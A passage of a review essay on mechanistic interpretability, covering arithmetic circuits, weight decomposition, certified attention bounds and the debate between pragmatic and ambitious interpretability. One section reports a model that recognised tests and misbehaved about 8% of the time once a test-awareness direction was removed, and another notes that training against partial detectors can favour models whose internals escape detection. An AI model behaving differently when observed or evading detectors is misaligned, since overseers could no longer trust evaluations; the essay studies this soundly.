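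Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that correct networks need not look like this. In the example, [ ] and { } are already closed, so they should not affect the next prediction. A network can achieve this if the contributions of the two brackets in each closed pair cancel. For a class of small transformers, they derived a condition of this kind that solutions must satisfy, and showed that it leaves so much freedom that the attention pattern in a layer can be almost random. In their experiments, ordinary training also produced very different solutions, even when they severely restricted the architecture.

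Solutions for modular addition form a family too, but a researcher can identify each member by its frequencies and phases. The bracket networks have no comparable list of parameters to fit. Researchers can still measure the cancellation condition in a trained network, much as they can measure φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ for addition. But hand-written weights for the bracket task are only one of many dissimilar solutions, so their success on the task is no reason to expect a trained network to resemble them.

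## How much exactness survives in language models

Whole-number addition is the best place to look for something like Gromov's formula in a language model, if one exists, because it is the language model task closest to modular addition, which has a known exact solution. Although an ordinary sum doesn't wrap around as it would modulo p, its last digit follows addition modulo 10. For example, the last digit of 47 + 85 is 7 + 5 modulo 10, whatever the other digits are.

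### Waves with round periods

*Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors in language models, reviews the evidence for waves in these models. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that language models represent numbers with periodic features, or waves. The MLP layers use slow waves to estimate the size of an answer, and the attention layers use fast waves for modular arithmetic. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the numbers lie on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A number's position around the helix gives its value modulo some period, and its position along the axis gives its size. To add a and b, the models combine their helices into the helix for a + b.

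In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the waves of the sum itself in the language model Llama. They gave it sums a + b of two numbers between 1 and 199. For each period T from 1 to 150, they trained two linear probes (weighted sums of the activations) to predict the cosine and the sine of 2π(a + b)/T. The probes began to work around layer 15, where the model brings the two numbers together, and fit noticeably better at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

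Llama's periods all divide 100, which suits numbers written in base ten, and they differ from the periods in the small networks. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, frequency 14 has a period of 113/14, or about 8.1, and another training run would have produced other frequencies.

The four waves also cannot determine the sum alone. For 47 + 85 = 132, they give these remainders:

| Period | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
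|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 132 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The last remainder implies the other three, so the waves determine the sum only modulo 20. That leaves 20 candidates, which are 12, 32, 52 and so on up to 392. To choose 132, the model must also estimate the sum with an error of less than 10. The axis of the helix or a slower wave could supply this estimate. Gromov's formula includes no such estimate, because numbers modulo p have no size.

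Feucht and colleagues also tested questions about hours, months and weekdays, which are modular addition problems. A small network trained only on months would presumably learn waves that repeat a whole number of times every 12 months. Llama instead adds in base ten and then converts the result. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February. Probes trained only on ordinary sums picked up similar patterns in all three kinds of question. Yet Bhalla and colleagues found that the days of the week form a circle in a Llama model's activations. Such a circle is therefore weak evidence that the model adds by moving around it.

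### Waves or a collection of partial rules

In an earlier account, from 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of partial rules rather than a single algorithm. One rule might favour answers between 120 and 140, and another might favour answers that end in 2. A model can get the sum by combining enough of these rules.

This account conflicts less with the waves than it seems to, because Gromov's formula, examined one neuron at a time, also looks like a collection of partial rules. In the 18-neuron network for p = 5, a single neuron gives its highest score for 3 + 4 to the wrong answer, and only the total over all the neurons favors the right one. But the formula relates the rules to one another. A neuron's frequency and phases fix all its weights, and the phases of different neurons must balance. To show that a language model adds by such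 a formula, someone would have to find relations of this kind between its neurons, not just waves in its activations.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports this caution. It compares how different language models represent numbers and finds periodic structure in all of them. But only some of the models make the numbers linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort them into classes. This depends on the combination of training data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer (the program that splits text into the tokens a model reads and writes).

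The tokenizer matters most for models that learn only addition. Suppose each token holds three digits and the model has to compute 472,815 + 369,540. The last token of the answer is 355, the last three digits of 815 + 540 = 1,355. The model therefore has to add modulo 1,000, and models trained this way reliably develop circles. If the whole answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and circles are one of several representations that can appear, depending haphazardly on the optimizer.

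The waves do explain some behaviour. *Close enough?* reports that Štefánik and colleagues can predict a model's accuracy at arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves. It also describes a model of errors in long sums, in which noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary and makes the answer off by one. But none of these researchers wrote down a language model's weights or deduced its accuracy from them. The closest match to the formula in a larger network is still the transformer of Exoo and colleagues, which learned only arithmetic.

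Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues add that most circuit discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, and that an explanation may identify one real mechanism but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Nobody has a formula to compare with most of what a language model does, so some researchers have settled for weaker kinds of exactness. They split the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, or prove something about a model's behaviour near one input.

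### A language model's weights in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up all the weights of a language model except the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. They trained the model themselves on ordinary text, and it is small, with four layers and 67 million weights. Like its predecessor SPD, their method, VPD, predicts which rank-one pieces of the weights matter, here at each position in a text.

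The main change from SPD to VPD concerns pieces that cancel each other out, like the spare nodes that strict interchange training penalises. Switching off such a pair together leaves the answer intact, so a lenient test that does this would mark both pieces as unimportant, even though switching off either one alone ruins the answer. SPD tests the supposedly unimportant pieces only at random strengths, while VPD also searches for the strengths that do the most damage and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

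The result has about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at any one position. The table shows how well the model predicts text when the pieces replace its matrices. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
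| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The figure of 2.72 is the least informative, since it shows only that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights. The last two rows test the claim that a few pieces suffice at each position. At a loss of 3.02, the model gives the actual next token about 27% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every layer, but of a far smaller model, and they warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

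The harshest test searches longer for damaging strengths. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions bear little resemblance to the original's. The search finds actual settings that cause this damage, whereas the worst cases assumed in compact proofs may never occur. The model itself never runs with these settings, however. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the decomposition clearly falls short of their ideal, in which every selection of pieces that includes the important ones reproduces the output.

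The explanation is also roughly as long as the weights it explains. The split matrices contain about 28 million weights. Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on its matrix, so the pieces in use take between 15 and 38 million. The explanation is shorter at each position, where 205 pieces amount to less than 3% of the weights. By contrast, in the exact solution for p = 113, a frequency and two phases determine all 339 weights of a neuron, whatever the input.

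People can make sense of many of the pieces. They tend to be active on coherent categories of text, and in attention layers they typically span several heads, which a search over whole heads would miss. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between gendered pronouns, and they edited its weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. The edit is the best evidence that the pieces are useful, since an edit based on a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to work. Still, people have to interpret each piece separately, and they can't calculate the remaining pieces from the ones they know.

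### Guarantees near a given input

The other weaker kind of exactness still requires a proof, but only for a smaller set of inputs. The verifiers for the task of finding the largest of K numbers cover every possible list. Hadad and colleagues instead choose a few inputs and look for a circuit whose output stays within δ of the full network's on every input within ε of any chosen one. To prove that a circuit does this, they combine it with the full network into one larger network that gives both the same input, then use an existing verification program to bound the difference between the two outputs.

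Hadad and colleagues can also require a circuit to work when the parts outside it are patched with any values they could take over a whole region of inputs, instead of testing only averages or a sample of values. Circuits they found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input. They tested image classifiers, not language models.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the idea to attention in two small language models, BERT-tiny and GPT-2 Small. It bounds how far each attention weight can move when the input token vectors change slightly, then checks whether the head must still attend most to the same token. The bounds are more useful because attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges would let the first two weights tie at 0.5. But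 the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first must stay the largest.

Earlier researchers gave two heads in GPT-2 Small the same label because both attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, the method certified one head in every case and the other in only one. The certificates sharpen the difference between the heads, but a simple count would have revealed part of it. On the unchanged sentences, the first head attended to the expected token in all 60 and the second in only 36. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore overstates its case when it presents the gap as invisible to anyone inspecting single inputs.

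The certified regions are also tiny. In the calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% as large as the smallest change that replaces one token with another. The comparison of the two heads used changes of 0.0005, and at 0.002 neither head passed. Regions this small contain no other sentence, so apart from the original sentence, the guarantee covers only vectors that no text produces. The method can also handle a region that contains several paraphrases of a sentence, but for such regions it certified BERT-tiny's two first-layer heads in at most 57% of cases.

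Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search over 450 cases found no counterexample, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the estimates are safe. A proven error bound exists as a fallback, but it is much looser.

### A formal perspective on replacement networks

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies two kinds of replacement network, sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Its results are practical and more limited than its title suggests, and they do not prove that interpretability must fail. Both kinds of network use sparse features, but a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output. People usually derive explanations of a model from its replacement, so an explanation is only as good as the match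 between the two networks.

In one example, a sentence about a culture activates features for cultivating a pathogen. After a synonym swap, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would no longer see a reason for concern.

They measured how often this happens by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. The table converts their overlap scores into the approximate number of features that remain in the top 20, at the layer with the lowest overlap.

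| Model and replacement | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen 1.5B, sparse autoencoder | 11 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise both come from the first row, the worst case in their tests. A changed feature can also be correct, because GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes, and a faithful replacement should change in those cases too.

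Stability alone would also be the wrong goal, since a replacement that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable. Ladner and Althoff therefore prove that no coordinate of the replacement's output differs from the model's by more than δ anywhere in a region around a sentence. For GPT-2, the bounds get worse in later layers. Attacks also find larger actual errors in those layers, so overestimation by the method does not fully explain the worse bounds.

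Training the replacement to satisfy the verifier lowered the bound for one sparse autoencoder by about 90% and left it with fewer active features. Even so, the proof guarantees the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features when the wording changes.

The guarantees rest on two assumptions:

- The region at each layer is the smallest convex set around a sample of activations from reworded sentences. A rewording outside the sample could produce activations outside that region.
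- Each layer gets its own proof. To verify the whole model, the region at each layer would have to contain everything that the previous layer can produce. For one layer of GPT-2, the region is about five times too small.

Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement can also be incomplete, because it may have no feature for something the model represents. Their results therefore show how unreliable many current replacements are and how to measure this, but they don't set a limit on how good replacements can become.

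### Understand small networks first, or use partial tools now

Neel Nanda, first author of the transformer study on modular addition, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he no longer expected interpretability to fully reverse engineer AI models. He thought detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be enough to help if other safety methods filled the gaps.

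His team explained the change that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its best argument is the example of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They got this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, despite having only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

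The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that lower reconstruction error had taught them little, because nobody knew what level of error was good enough. It is equally unclear whether a loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71 is good enough. They see other obstacles to full understanding. When a researcher removes one part of a model, other parts can compensate, so interventions can be misleading. Modern models also act over many steps and use tools, which makes the algorithm to explain much more complicated. The team holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because such models may have quirks that don't generalise, an objection that applies directly to research on exact weight solutions.

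Leo Gao of OpenAI replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing for himself rather than his team. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Programmers who switch to a real debugger often find that many of their assumptions were wrong. Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming. He also argues that future models will differ from current ones, and that a method is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

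Gao thinks researchers can measure progress without defining full understanding. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small had more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need about half a dozen channels and neurons.

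The weakness of these circuits is that they come from new models trained to have sparse connections. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such training will become cheap enough for the most capable models. Gao accepts that this training can't scale that far, but he expects that a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make one the size of GPT-2. One of his readers wants to start even smaller, with one-layer models, and to move to two layers and then four only after fully understanding the previous size.

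Another reader objected that full understanding is unattainable, however fast the research goes. To answer even one question about a model with certainty, someone would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. If the goal is only a good heuristic argument, it is hard to see how the ambitious approach still differs from the pragmatic one. This is a strong objection to the goal of certainty but a weaker one to the research itself, most of which the same reader wants to continue.

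The best reply is that if developers select or train models by what a partial tool detects, they also favour models whose internals escape detection. A third reader therefore argues that pragmatic methods have a limit and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade, though nobody in the exchange had evidence for the second claim.

In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic argued that planning for impact steers people away from breakthroughs, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Others answered that most progress comes from small steps. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity and that ambitious reverse engineering should remain one bet among several, but it insists that ambitious work be judged by results on tasks rather than by approximation error.

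By that standard, the work on modular addition has had a modest success. *Convergent Evolution* describes a 2025 result in which models learned arithmetic better when researchers built periodic features into them. The idea of waves carried over from small networks to language models, although the frequencies and the formula for the weights did not. The pragmatic side has the better case on speed, because ARC's network of 432 weights still has no full explanation and the language models that developers now need to check are many millions of times larger.
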